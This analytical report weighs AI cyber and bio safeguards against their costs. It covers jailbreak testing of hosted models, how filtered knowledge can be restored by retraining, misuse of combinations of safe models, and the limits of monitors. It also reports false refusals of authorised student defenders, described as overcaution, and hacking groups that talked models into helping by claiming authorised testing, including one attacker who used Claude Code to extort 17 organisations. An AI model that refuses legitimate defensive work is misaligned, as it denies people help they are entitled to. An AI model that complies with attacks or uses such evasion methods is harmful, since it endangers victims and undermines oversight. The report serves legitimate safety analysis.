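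Anthropic released most of these results and chose what to report. An outside test, *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), used automated attacks to try to make the models comply with 7,826 harmful requests, and had three other models check each apparent success. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 both resisted most attacks. Disguising requests in a fixed way almost never worked, and most of the successes came from attacks that adjusted to the model's replies. A test that only replays known jailbreaks, like the one with 30 public techniques, will therefore make safeguards look stronger than they are against a persistent attacker.

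People also disagree about what counts as a break. Soon after the launch, a jailbreaker who calls himself Pliny the Liberator announced that he had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) treated this as a failure of the restriction. Anthropic replied that his examples did not prove a real jailbreak of its core safety systems, according to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*. A few prohibited answers would show that the classifiers have gaps, but not that someone could use Fable 5 for a whole attack. Anthropic reports no evidence of a jailbreak in its critical category for the later Fable 5.1, which is a narrower claim than saying nobody has broken the safeguards.

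UK AISI has the longest independent testing record across companies. By December 2025 it had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. A method that was already public broke one model's biology safeguards in ten minutes. For another model, released six months later, an expert needed more than seven hours and a new method. Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team, said in his 2025 talk *State of Jailbreaks* that jailbreaking took about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content, and that open-weight models were 15 times easier to break.

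Safeguards against hacking requests seem to have improved since then, at least at some companies. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported in May 2026 that Davies's team needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. UK AISI attributes the gains to the money and work that companies put into defence. It found almost no correlation between a model's score on a science test and its resistance to attacks, so more capable models are not automatically harder to break.

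Attackers' tools have improved too. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems (*Updates on AISI's work*). Such automation could reduce the hours an attacker needs even as safeguards improve. Developers can respond once they know of a weakness. CyberScoop reported that US and UK government testers found a universal jailbreak so serious that Anthropic rebuilt its safeguards instead of patching them.

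The hours needed to break safeguards are hard to compare across tests. OpenAI gave AISI versions of its models with some guardrails removed, unreleased prototypes, and the reasoning of the systems that monitor for misuse. Criminals have none of these, so they would presumably need longer than AISI did, but they can work for months, while testers often have days. Skill seems to matter more than total hours. AISI made progress on Fable 5 in a short session after a bounty programme had failed in over 1,000 hours, and outside experts broke the two-stage classifier that paid participants had failed to break.

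### Restoring knowledge that developers removed

Classifiers do not protect open-weight models, so developers have to keep dangerous knowledge out of the models themselves. The relevant measure is how hard it is to put that knowledge back.

*Deep Ignorance* trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on a full collection of text and some on a filtered one. The stricter of its filters removed about 8% of the documents. Unlearning typically fails within a few hundred steps of retraining on dangerous material, but the filtered models withstood both harmless retraining and 10,000 steps of retraining on biology papers.

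Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that ten thousand training steps take about ten hours on one high-end chip and cost roughly $50. That is a trivial sum, but they add that an attacker would also need a suitable set of documents and the skill to retrain a model, which some attackers lack.

Attackers can also avoid retraining by giving the model the missing text. *Deep Ignorance* tested this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when the abstract was included with the question. Adding circuit breaking, a safeguard that disrupts how a model processes dangerous topics, prevented the models from using the abstracts. But no defence it tested withstood retraining and supplied text together. *Deep Ignorance* also points out that an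 attacker who can find the text could simply read it, so the model may add little. This argument is more reassuring about experts than about novices who need the text explained.

Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at AISI, tested filtering on specialised biology models by training protein models of five sizes, with and without viral proteins in the data. As the models grew, the filtered ones' predictions of the effects of mutations in viral proteins improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones' did, but their predictions for other proteins improved almost as much. Most of the loss was in predictions for retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, while predictions for the influenza family hardly changed. Training the filtered models on the missing proteins restored the lost performance at every size, and cost between $47 and $79 for the largest model.

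Two other assessments reach similar conclusions. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* reports that retraining quickly recovered some of the excluded knowledge, and that a filtered model may still contain useful signals about viruses. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes an experiment on Evo 2, a DNA model whose training data excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. Retraining it on sequences from 110 viruses that infect humans partly restored its ability to handle such viruses. GovAI concludes that filtering slows or deters attackers but does not block them, and notes that retraining has historically taken time and skill. AI agents that write and run code could supply some of that skill.

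A newer method is harder to undo than filtering alone. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filter the data and also periodically train the model to become worse at predicting the unwanted text. With a one-billion-parameter model, an attacker needed over 20 times as much retraining text to reverse this as to reverse filtering alone. If the same factor applied to the *Deep Ignorance* models, the cost of reversal would rise from about $50 to about $1,000. An organised group could still easily afford that, although collecting enough relevant text might be harder than paying for the computing. Glarou and Jaggi tested the method on medical research in general, which many defenders need. Developers would have to show that it works on a much narrower set of topics before they could use it without removing medical knowledge from the model.

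### Models that are safe alone but not together

A model can pass all of these tests and still help an attacker, because the attacker may also have other models. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt point out in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024) that many harmful tasks consist of a difficult part that is harmless in itself and an easy part that is plainly malicious. An attacker can get a strong model to do the difficult part, since nothing about it looks wrong, and a weak model without effective safeguards to do the rest, without jailbreaking either one.

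In one experiment, researchers asked for 300 pieces of working software, each with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus refused to write them, and the open-weight model Llama 2 70B was mostly unable to, so each model alone succeeded about 3% of the time or less. Together they succeeded 43% of the time. The AI model GPT-4 graded the results, so the exact figures are uncertain, but grading errors are unlikely to explain a difference this large. Combinations usually succeeded more often when either model was better.

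The gain was smaller when the weak model needed less help. Mixtral, another open-weight model, scored 25% alone and 31% with Claude 3 Opus. The best open-weight models are now far more capable than either, so attackers may need a restricted model for fewer parts of a task. Those parts would be the hardest ones, where the strongest models can help most.

Testing one model at a time therefore leaves out part of the risk. A model's uplift includes what it adds in combination with an attacker's other tools, even through requests that its classifiers correctly label harmless. A stricter classifier would not solve the problem, because it would have to block requests for ordinary software that thousands of legitimate programmers also make. Test results also go out of date quickly, because the release of a new open-weight model can raise the risk from an existing hosted model that has not changed.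 Jones and colleagues recommend that developers test their models together with others and keep testing after release.

### Whether an imperfect barrier is worth having

Experts eventually break almost every safeguard, so the case for safeguards depends on whether they are useful even if they sometimes fail. Anthropic accepts that it probably cannot prevent all universal jailbreaks. It aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them on a large scale. It stores all traffic to Fable 5 for 30 days, partly to find attacks spread over many requests.

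Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI* explains why weak detection can be enough. Repeated attempts help an attacker get past a classifier, but they also give the developer more chances to catch the attacker. Suppose that building a biological weapon takes 100 questions to a model, and that the monitoring system detects only 5% of such questions. An attacker would have a 0.6% chance of escaping detection all 100 times. The developer would therefore catch 99.4% of attackers before they finished, and could ban them and report them to the police.

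The result depends on how many questions an attacker needs to ask. If ten are enough, the developer catches only 40% of attackers. The result also depends on each question being an independent chance of detection. If the monitor always detected the methods used by 5% of attackers and never those used by the rest, it would still flag 5% of dangerous questions on average, but 95% of attackers would finish undetected. Redwood Research proposes several different monitors, so that one trick is unlikely to work on all of them, and identity checks, so that a banned user cannot simply open a new account. It also recommends letting testers rehearse on a copy of the system, as a serious attacker might.

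Opponents can reply that such a barrier stops only unskilled attackers, and the tests partly support them. Experts got through in hours, while AISI expects that a novice would take far longer to develop a similar attack. Seven hours of an expert's time is a small expense for a criminal group hoping for a large ransom. Redwood Research itself notes that thousands of people already hack for a living, so AI would add to cybercrime mainly by making their work cheaper. It also doubts that a company could check the identity of everyone who uses its main service, and says its proposals do nothing about open-weight models.

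Stopping unskilled attackers matters much more in biology than in hacking, because one of the main fears is that a model will give expert help to people who could not otherwise build a weapon. Anthropic now also worries about well-resourced groups, and a barrier that delays them by a day adds little protection. Even against novices, the barrier lasts only while working jailbreaks stay private. Someone with no skill can copy a published one, like the method that took AISI ten minutes to find and apply. A company can then block the jailbreak in a hosted model, but not in downloaded copies. An imperfect barrier is therefore most useful on a hosted model, against attackers who need a lot of help and whose identity the company knows. Those conditions fit biological weapons better than hacking.

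None of these tests records what a blocked attacker does next. Participants earn money by breaking one particular model, so the organisers have no reason to track whether they give up or try another. A real attacker cares about the result and can use any model, tool or accomplice that will provide it. A request blocked in a test could represent an attack that a real attacker would have abandoned or one they would have completed another way, and the restriction would have prevented the harm only in the first case.

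## Measurements of what restrictions cost defenders

A restriction can do net harm if the refusals it causes slow defenders down enough. Researchers and AI companies have started to measure how often models refuse defenders, but they have not yet measured the effects of those refusals.

### False refusals in a student competition

The most detailed measurement comes from Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations to AI developers. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 conversations from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, a US event in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. An earlier benchmark, CyberSecEval 2, also counted false refusals in cybersecurity, but it used artificial exercises, whereas the competition prompts came from people responding to a staged attack.

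Each conversation is one request and one answer from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4o or Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 70B, all released in 2024. The organisers had authorised the students' work, so the study counts every refusal as a false refusal.

| Conversations | Share refused |
|---|---|
| All | 12.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.6% |
| With attack vocabulary | 30.5% |
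| Without attack vocabulary | 11.2% |
| User mentions authorisation | 21.8% |
| User does not mention it | 11.6% |
| System hardening (securing a system's configuration) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

The models refused prompts containing attack vocabulary, meaning any of eleven terms such as "exploit", "payload", "shell" and "bypass", 2.72 times as often as other prompts. But the published rates imply that only about 120 of the 2,390 prompts contained one of these terms, and that they led to about 37 of the 291 refusals, so nearly nine in ten refusals followed prompts with none of the terms. The two groups also contained different requests, and those with attack vocabulary may have been riskier.

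Campbell and colleagues then trained classifiers to predict which prompts the models had refused, and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A classifier given only whether a prompt contained attack words or mentioned authorisation scored 0.572, while one that used embeddings (numerical summaries of a text's meaning) scored 0.827. Refusals seem to have depended on what a request resembled as a whole, so a defender could not reliably avoid them by leaving out a few words.

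Models refused more often when students said the work was authorised. This could be because students mentioned authorisation mainly when they expected a refusal. To test this, the researchers had a language model remove the mentions of authorisation and keep the technical content, and the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Llama refused one student's request for a tool that would try default passwords on every web application on a network, to train "our cyber athletes". It complied when the student reworded the request and described the purpose as a cybersecurity challenge to "enhance our skills". Attackers could also use such a tool, so not everyone would call the refusal a mistake.

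The rewording result is suggestive but rests on few cases. About 130 prompts mentioned authorisation, so the fall amounts to roughly 11 refusals. The paper also doesn't describe resending the original prompts as a control, and models sometimes answer a request they have just refused. The highest refusal rate, 50% for prompts with both attack vocabulary and a mention of authorisation, comes from about ten prompts.

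Campbell and colleagues suggest that models learn to treat claims of authorisation as suspicious because attackers often make false ones in jailbreaks. If so, the suspicion is partly reasonable, because attackers could easily misuse a model that accepted every user's claim to be a defender.

### How far to trust the competition figures

The researchers identified refusals by searching the answers for stock phrases, such as "I'm unable to" and "could be misused for". This method counts a full answer with a warning as a refusal, and misses an evasive answer that contains none of the phrases. When three of the researchers labelled 200 answers by hand, their labels matched the automatic ones 80% of the time. The automatic method labelled 50% of the answers as refusals, and the researchers labelled 35%.

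The true overall refusal rate could be higher or lower than the published 12.2%, so the data don't support Campbell and colleagues' conclusion that their published rates are upper bounds. Their figures imply that, in a sample of 200 answers, the search wrongly flagged 35 and missed 5 real refusals. The search flagged half of the sample but only 12.2% of the full set, so missed refusals matter more in the full set. If 65% of flagged answers and 5% of unflagged ones were real refusals there, as in the sample, the true overall rate would be about 12.3%. Five missed refusals are too few for a precise estimate.

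Comparisons between groups are less reliable. Answers about exploits probably contain more warnings, which the search would wrongly count as refusals, so the real effect of attack vocabulary may be smaller than the effect shown in the table.

The refusal rates for particular tasks need the most caution. Campbell and colleagues do not give the number of prompts in each category, so 43.8% could mean 7 refusals out of 16 or 70 out of 160. A prompt's category alone was barely useful for predicting refusals (a score of 0.569), which suggests that the categories with high refusal rates were small. The result for system hardening is also surprising, because securing a configuration usually requires little discussion of attacks.

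The models tested are also out of date. They came out before Anthropic added classifiers that block cybersecurity requests to its strongest models, and nobody appears to have repeated the test on models from 2026. The study is good evidence that false refusals were common when these defenders asked for help, but it can't show how common they are now.

### What developers' averages leave out

For newer models, the main figures come from the companies that sell them. The best known is Anthropic's statement that Fable 5 switched to a weaker model in under 5% of sessions. As The Hacker News (2026) pointed out, this figure includes justified blocks, so it puts an upper limit on the total disruption across all users but doesn't measure false refusals.

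Security staff could have a much higher fallback rate than the average across all sessions. If a group accounts for less than 5% of sessions, every one of its sessions could include a fallback while the overall average stayed below 5%. As an invented example, if security staff accounted for 2% of sessions, and fallbacks occurred in 60% of their sessions and 1% of everyone else's, the average would be about 2.2%. The average also doesn't show repeated interruptions, because a session with twenty fallbacks counts the same as a session with one.

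CovertSwarm's *Claude Fable 5* says that for anyone in security work, "that 5% is the job". CovertSwarm sells security testing, which Fable 5's classifiers block by design. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, had a more telling complaint. According to longform.social, he told the trade publication CSO that Fable 5 had sent his routine work on incident response, detection and basic forensics to Opus 4.8. Anthropic lists incident response and threat hunting among the benign uses that its classifiers should allow, so if Lee described his tasks accurately, these were false refusals by the company's own standard. His account covers only his own early tests.

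Anthropic also acknowledges blocking "a large fraction" of low-risk dual-use requests, a category that includes finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find. Users still get an answer from Opus 4.8, which may be just as good for simple tasks, but they lose more on advanced work. Anthropic reports in its system card that Mythos 5, which lacks the cybersecurity classifiers, scores far ahead of Opus 4.8 on tests of skills such as exploit development.

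A comparison in Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* comes closer to isolating how much the safeguards reduce performance. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different levels of safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. Anthropic says fallbacks probably lowered Fable 5.1's results. The gap may partly be chance. It would presumably be larger on security work, where the classifiers intervene more often than in general coding.

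Anthropic's reported 60% cut in cybersecurity interventions is harder to interpret. Anthropic describes it in two different ways, once as a fall in false positives and once as a fall in all interventions per session for users of its coding tool. Part of the cut came from a rule change that lets Fable 5.1 look for vulnerabilities in source code. Penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system), writing exploits and scanning compiled programs for flaws still trigger a fallback. Without the rate before the cut, nobody can work out how often interventions still occur.

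OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often the company's models completed the most sensitive requests, such as those for chains of exploits and ways around a login. There is no published sample of everyday defensive work to compare these results with.

| Model | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard version | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol without its outer filters, for approved defenders | 2.0% |
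| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95.0% |

Removing the filters around GPT-5.6 Sol hardly changed its completion rate, so nearly all of these refusals must have come from the model's own training. For this kind of request, exempting a defender from the filters achieves little unless the company also trains the model to refuse less. A model made for vetted security researchers still refused some requests (the middle figure), and the researchers complained to OpenAI about the refusals.

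These percentages don't measure how often models wrongly refuse ordinary defenders. One of the test requests is for a program that bypasses a Mac's password store and decrypts the browser's cookies, which would be as useful to a thief as to a security tester. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards "can also block legitimate defensive work" but doesn't say how often. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders face high refusal rates across the leading models, but it doesn't give a number either.

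A higher completion rate doesn't always mean better work, either. GPT-5.6-Cyber scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on OpenAI's test of finding and reporting vulnerabilities. OpenAI attributes the lower score to shorter, less detailed reports.

### Judging requests by their technical content

Reducing false refusals without helping attackers requires a better way to tell defenders' requests from attackers'. Campbell and colleagues want models to reason about the user's intent and take authorisation into account. In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) propose judging a request by what it would technically accomplish and ignoring stated intent, because attackers can lie about it. They developed the framework at Irregular, an AI security company, with partial funding from the UK's AISI.

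Their opening example is a request to search a company's cloud storage for files with words like "password" in their names, download them and delete the access logs. Three leading models refused the request when it was introduced one way and complied when it was introduced another way, although the requested actions were identical. Compliance looks like the worse error here, since defenders rarely need to delete access logs.

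The framework rates each request on five properties:

- how much of an attack the model would carry out
- how much harm that attack could do
- how much expertise the answer would supply
- how much the answer could improve security
- how often legitimate users make such requests

Requests to a model differ in how much they contribute to an attack. Checking code for syntax errors contributes nothing. Looking for common vulnerabilities contributes a little, and writing exploits as well contributes much more. If the user also asks the model to find vulnerable targets on the internet and run the exploits against them, the model would carry out nearly the whole attack.

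The five ratings can distinguish requests that look almost the same. Linder and colleagues compare two questions about making a program start automatically, one for Windows and one for a Cisco network device. Standard catalogues of attack techniques put both in the same category. Security experts rated the Windows question low risk, fairly common and within the ability of someone with one to three years' experience. They rated the Cisco question medium risk, uncommon and expert-level. A developer could therefore allow the first and refuse the second. But the strictest sample policy in the paper would refuse both, because it requires at least a moderate defensive benefit and the experts rated the benefit of each negligible.

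Applying the framework to millions of requests would require automatic ratings, and even the experts disagreed on some ratings. For example, they disagreed on whether extracting data from the file that holds a Windows network's password records takes one to three years' experience or more than three. Their estimates of how often defenders make a request also depended on where they had worked. Irregular's *Same Request, Different Outcome* therefore describes the framework as "a structured synthesis of expert judgment, rather than objective measurement".

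Attackers can also split a harmful task into requests that each look minor, and a system that rates one request at a time will miss this. An analyst defending against an ongoing intrusion may need an answer that is rare, advanced and dangerous in the wrong hands, but the request itself doesn't show that the analyst is entitled to it. Linder and colleagues suggest giving verified users more permissive rules, which would supply some of the missing context.

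The framework also leaves out how often attackers make each request, though the paper lists this as a possible addition. Anderljung and Hazell's Value Ratio requires that number. Linder and colleagues show how a developer could write a more consistent policy, but they have not tested whether a model that followed it would refuse fewer defenders or stop more attackers.

### Moving to open-weight models

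Defenders who get too many refusals can use an open-weight model instead. Cisco Talos, the threat research group at Cisco, which sells security products, advises security teams to measure how often models refuse their requests and to arrange an alternative in advance. It describes several ways to arrange one, each with its own drawbacks.

A team can run a model on its own hardware, where no outside company can block its requests, but getting the chips may take months and few teams have the specialists to run the hardware. Renting dedicated computing avoids most of that work, but it is scarce, and shared services may also filter requests. Organisations in one industry could also pay for a shared model, but they would have to agree on rules for its use, and they would all need it at once during an industry-wide attack.

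The cheapest arrangement keeps the hosted model for most work and uses software to detect refusals and send each refused prompt to a smaller, unrestricted model. *Defensive Refusal Bias* argues that false refusals are likely to be especially damaging for automated defence because an AI agent cannot rephrase a request or try again. A backup model weakens this argument because it lets the agent continue, although the smaller model may do the task less well.

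Cisco Talos claims that attackers face none of this "safety penalty" and that open-weight models have closed most of the gap in reasoning, but it reports no refusal rates or delays of its own. AISI's July comparison still put open-weight models four to seven months behind on hacking tasks, so a defender who switches to one may lose some ability. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models and benefits when customers use several, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of its interventions. Neither Cisco Talos nor Axios reports how many defenders have switched.

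*Abliterated, but Better?* (Zabihi and Pelaseyed, 2026), a study for the AI security vendor Superagent, found that open-weight models marketed as having their refusals removed showed no consistent advantage on two security benchmarks. The researchers could not link the models' extra successes to fewer refusals.

The harm a refusal does to a defender, like the protection it gives against an attacker, depends on the best available substitute. If an open-weight model can do the task equally well, the defender loses only the time it takes to switch. That may be seconds for a team with an automatic backup, but weeks for a hospital that first has to buy hardware or get approval to use a foreign model. Better substitutes therefore reduce the harm to well-prepared defenders but don't help those who cannot switch.

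### From refusals to breaches

None of these measurements shows that refusals have slowed repairs or caused more breaches. A refusal leads to a breach only if it delays a repair or response and an attacker exploits the delay.

The student competition could have provided evidence on part of this sequence, because each team finished with a score. Campbell and colleagues say they calculated the correlation between teams' refusal rates and their scores, but they don't report it. Even a strong correlation would be hard to interpret, because teams under heavier attack might score lower and also ask more about malware, which would lead to more refusals. A better experiment would give randomly chosen teams a less restricted model and compare how long they and the other teams took to remove the intruders.

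Evidence of lost time is mostly anecdotal. OpenAI quotes an executive at the security company SpecterOps, who said that GPT-5.6-Cyber took less than a day to do work that earlier models had failed to do in weeks of on-and-off attempts. The new model is more capable as well as less likely to refuse, so it's unclear from the quotation how much of the delay came from refusals. OpenAI also chose the quotation to promote the product. Hugging Face documented its lockout during a real intrusion in more detail, but that is a single incident.

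How much a delay matters depends on what else is holding up the work. Suppose an analyst sends a model 40 requests a day, the model refuses 12% of them, and each refusal delays the work by ten minutes. The analyst loses about 48 minutes a day. At a firm that takes weeks to install updates, that loss would seldom change the date of a repair. During an intrusion, it could give the attacker time to reach more machines. A delay also does more damage if it affects a team whose software runs on millions of computers, because all of them remain vulnerable until the team finishes the repair.

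False refusals therefore probably do the most harm in incident response and in the search for flaws in widely used software. An average across all defenders would understate the harm there and overstate it for firms whose repairs are delayed by other things. Determining whether a restriction has passed the break-even point requires data on how quickly defenders repair their systems and how often attackers get in first, as well as the refusal rate.

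## What observed attacks show about switching to other models

The red-team tests did not record what a blocked attacker does next. Real attacks provide some evidence, but no single observer sees all of it. An AI company can monitor only its own models. Security firms can examine break-ins, but AI assistance often leaves no trace in the data that security products collect, according to *AI Security 2026* (2026) by the security company Sophos. In one case, Sophos could show that attackers had used AI only because their development tools were still on a device it examined.

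### Attackers who used hosted models

In mid-2025 one person used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to extort 17 organisations over about three months. SmarterArticles' *No Attacker, No Provider* (2026) retells the case from Anthropic's August 2025 threat report. Claude advised the attacker and carried out much of the work. The attacker used it to collect passwords, break into networks, copy bank details and medical records, and write ransom demands based on what each victim could afford. Some demands exceeded $500,000.

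The operation had already done serious harm when Anthropic disrupted it. The disruption still helped, because it cut off the attacker's access and let the company describe the method to other defenders. A refusal might have spared some victims, but on its own it would have taught defenders little, and the attacker could have taken the same plan to another model. A banned attacker can similarly open a new account or change supplier.

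Anthropic later studied 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The account holders had used AI in all 14 categories of a standard catalogue of attack techniques, from scouting a target to damaging it. The law firm Mishcon de Reya highlights Anthropic's evidence that AI let unskilled attackers work at the level of much more capable ones, in *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*. Restrictions are most likely to affect these unskilled attackers. But Anthropic selected the accounts because it had enough detail about them, so they may not be typical of the accounts it banned, let alone of attackers in general.

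Evidence from outside the AI companies shows that attackers also use other hosted models. Biasini (2026), in *Keep going, bro. You've got this!*, analysed prompt logs that Cisco Talos collected from attackers' machines. The attackers were running Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini and the coding tool Cursor. In July 2026 Saxe wrote that threat reports from Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic showed that AI had mostly improved existing tactics, especially reconnaissance and deceiving victims.

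Some attackers stay with a hosted model despite its safeguards. CrowdStrike, a US security company, examined the systems of four hacking groups active between May and August 2026. The groups mostly used versions of Claude and some DeepSeek models, according to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026), which summarises an article in WIRED. All four got past the models' safeguards, often by claiming that the work was authorised security testing. One group compromised at least 15 organisations.

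Refusals hindered these groups, but they could talk the models into helping. Their behaviour also counts against Saxe's expectation that attackers will avoid monitored models, though perhaps only for careless attackers. CrowdStrike could study the four groups because they had all left their servers open to the web. A group that protects its own systems better might also try harder to avoid an AI company's monitoring, and investigators would be less likely to learn which models it used.

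### Why attackers choose open-weight models

Much of the evidence about open-weight models comes from attacks with ARTEX, a free program for automated penetration testing that appeared in July 2026. ARTEX directs a team of AI agents through an intrusion, but the user has to connect it to a separate model, such as Claude, GPT or DeepSeek. The settings on a captured ARTEX system therefore show which model the attacker chose.

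The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), an alert from 13 November, reports that Chinese models were the most common on attacker-controlled systems and that DeepSeek's Flash models dominated. The FBI gives three reasons: the models were capable enough, they were fairly cheap, and they showed no noticeable guardrails when the user described the work as penetration testing.

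Only the last of these reasons concerns restrictions. An attacker who picked DeepSeek for its price would probably have done so even if Claude had refused nothing. The share of attackers who use open-weight models therefore doesn't measure how many switched because of refusals. Some of these attackers may never have tried a hosted American model.

The effect on monitoring is clearer. Vehent (2026) points out in *Agentic attackers are ramping up without frontier models* that banning accounts no longer works when attackers run a model on their own machines. Some attackers may instead rent an open-weight model from a hosting company, which could still log their requests and ban them. It is unclear how many ARTEX users do this.

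CrowdStrike discovered a campaign in October without depending on an AI company's logs. Its staff noticed the attacks as they happened, and it recovered some of the AI agents' transcripts, which the attackers' control server sometimes exposed. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) reports that a group linked to China, which CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda, used ARTEX with DeepSeek to target more than 200 organisations. Over 11 days, the group launched attacks in at least 14 countries from a single control server. It broke deeply into the foreign ministries of two Latin American countries and probably compromised a third.

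Even with those transcripts, CrowdStrike could not identify every model the group used. *ARTEX at Scale* (Trent, 2026) notes that the attackers also used a second commercial model, which remains unidentified. The campaign is therefore good evidence that DeepSeek was useful to a capable group, but it doesn't prove that the group could have managed without a leading hosted model.

### Resold access to hosted models

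Attackers can also reach a hosted model through someone else's account. Resellers obtain accounts or access keys, sometimes by theft, and sell access to people who don't want to identify themselves or who have been banned by the provider. In July 2026 Axios reported that underground markets were selling jailbroken models and AI-powered hacking services. Sophos describes one way thieves could get keys. Attackers exploited a flaw in LiteLLM, a program that connects companies to several AI models, and targeted databases that held the keys to those companies' AI accounts.

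Resale weakens bans and identity checks more than it weakens classifiers. The model's maker still processes each request and can block it, but sees the reseller's or the victim's account instead of the attacker's. If the maker bans that account, the attacker can buy access to another. This is a particular problem for trusted access, because a stolen key to a less restricted model would be worth more than an ordinary key.

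The trade is also evidence that hosted models still offer attackers something that free downloads do not, perhaps greater ability or the convenience of not having to run a large model themselves. If the advantage is greater ability, restrictions on hosted models still matter to these buyers.

### The rise in attacks in autumn 2026

On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026), the NCSC described attackers using programs like ARTEX with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". (Software uses an API to send requests to a hosted model.) The attacks had become faster, cheaper and more persistent, but they exploited known weaknesses, and good security practice would have prevented nearly all of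 them. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the NCSC added that the tools gave attackers no ability they could not already get. The attacks were also noisy, which made them easy to detect, though future tools may be stealthier.

Other authorities have reported similar activity. On 5 December the FBI warned that attackers had been using autonomous AI tools against governments, police forces and critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Constantin's *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (2026). Earlier that week CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, published guidance on ARTEX and similar tools. CISA said it had responded to incidents at federal, state, local and critical infrastructure organisations, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026).

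These reports are stronger evidence that AI-assisted attacks increased than of how much they increased. In December, the FBI named no victims and did not say how many incidents there were, as ThreatRoundup points out. Early figures can also be wrong. The FBI's November alert first said that one ARTEX attack had given the intruders access to more than 2,250 customers of a backup service. A later text, reproduced in Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026), mentions only attempted sign-ins. Not every disruption belongs in the count, either. Large outages hit American companies and agencies in the same month, but Stanton's *What is ARTEX?* (2026) found no evidence linking them to the tool.

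*UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 3 November officials warned of an "unprecedented rise" to come, but had not yet seen exploitation grow in step with the number of flaws that companies were finding. But three weeks later, the NCSC dated the rise to September. Victims may have taken weeks to report their incidents. Another possibility is that AI-assisted attacks partly replaced attacks that the same people would otherwise have made by hand, in which case total harm would have grown more slowly than the number of AI-assisted attacks.

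Restrictions also seem unlikely to have pushed attackers into this wave. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April and launched Fable 5 with strict classifiers in June, but the rise began in September, after the release of ARTEX, a free program that made cheap models much more useful for hacking. The FBI dates the first malicious use of ARTEX to August, about a month after its release. The new tool is a simpler explanation than refusals, although refusals may have influenced which model some attackers connected to it.

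An attempt to withdraw ARTEX had little visible effect. Its developer, who said it was meant for authorised testing, removed it from the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October, but copies and modified versions kept circulating. Between June and late November, internet scans found 8,427 exposed ARTEX control panels, of which 7,596 (90%) first appeared after the removal. Some belonged to researchers and legitimate testers, and publicity about the attacks probably attracted new users of every kind. The number might have been higher without the removal. But anyone who wanted the program could evidently still get it, just as people can still get copies of an open-weight model after its maker stops offering downloads.

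### How the open-weight time lag limits a restriction

Restricting a hosted model can keep an ability from attackers only until they get a good substitute. Saxe puts open-weight models "a few months behind" the leading hosted ones overall. In July 2026, AISI measured a lag of four to seven months on hacking tasks. MLex's *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* reports AISI's warning that open models could soon have abilities similar to Mythos's. By November, Kimi K3.1 Pro had matched Mythos 5 on three of AISI's simulated networks, about five months after Mythos 5 launched.

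The lag varies with the task. Lawfare cites an evaluation of Kimi 2.5, an earlier open-weight model released in late January 2026. On structured security tasks, it was competitive with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, which were only one to two months older, but it was worse at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Developers mainly want to restrict that harder work, so the longer estimates of the lag are more relevant to them.

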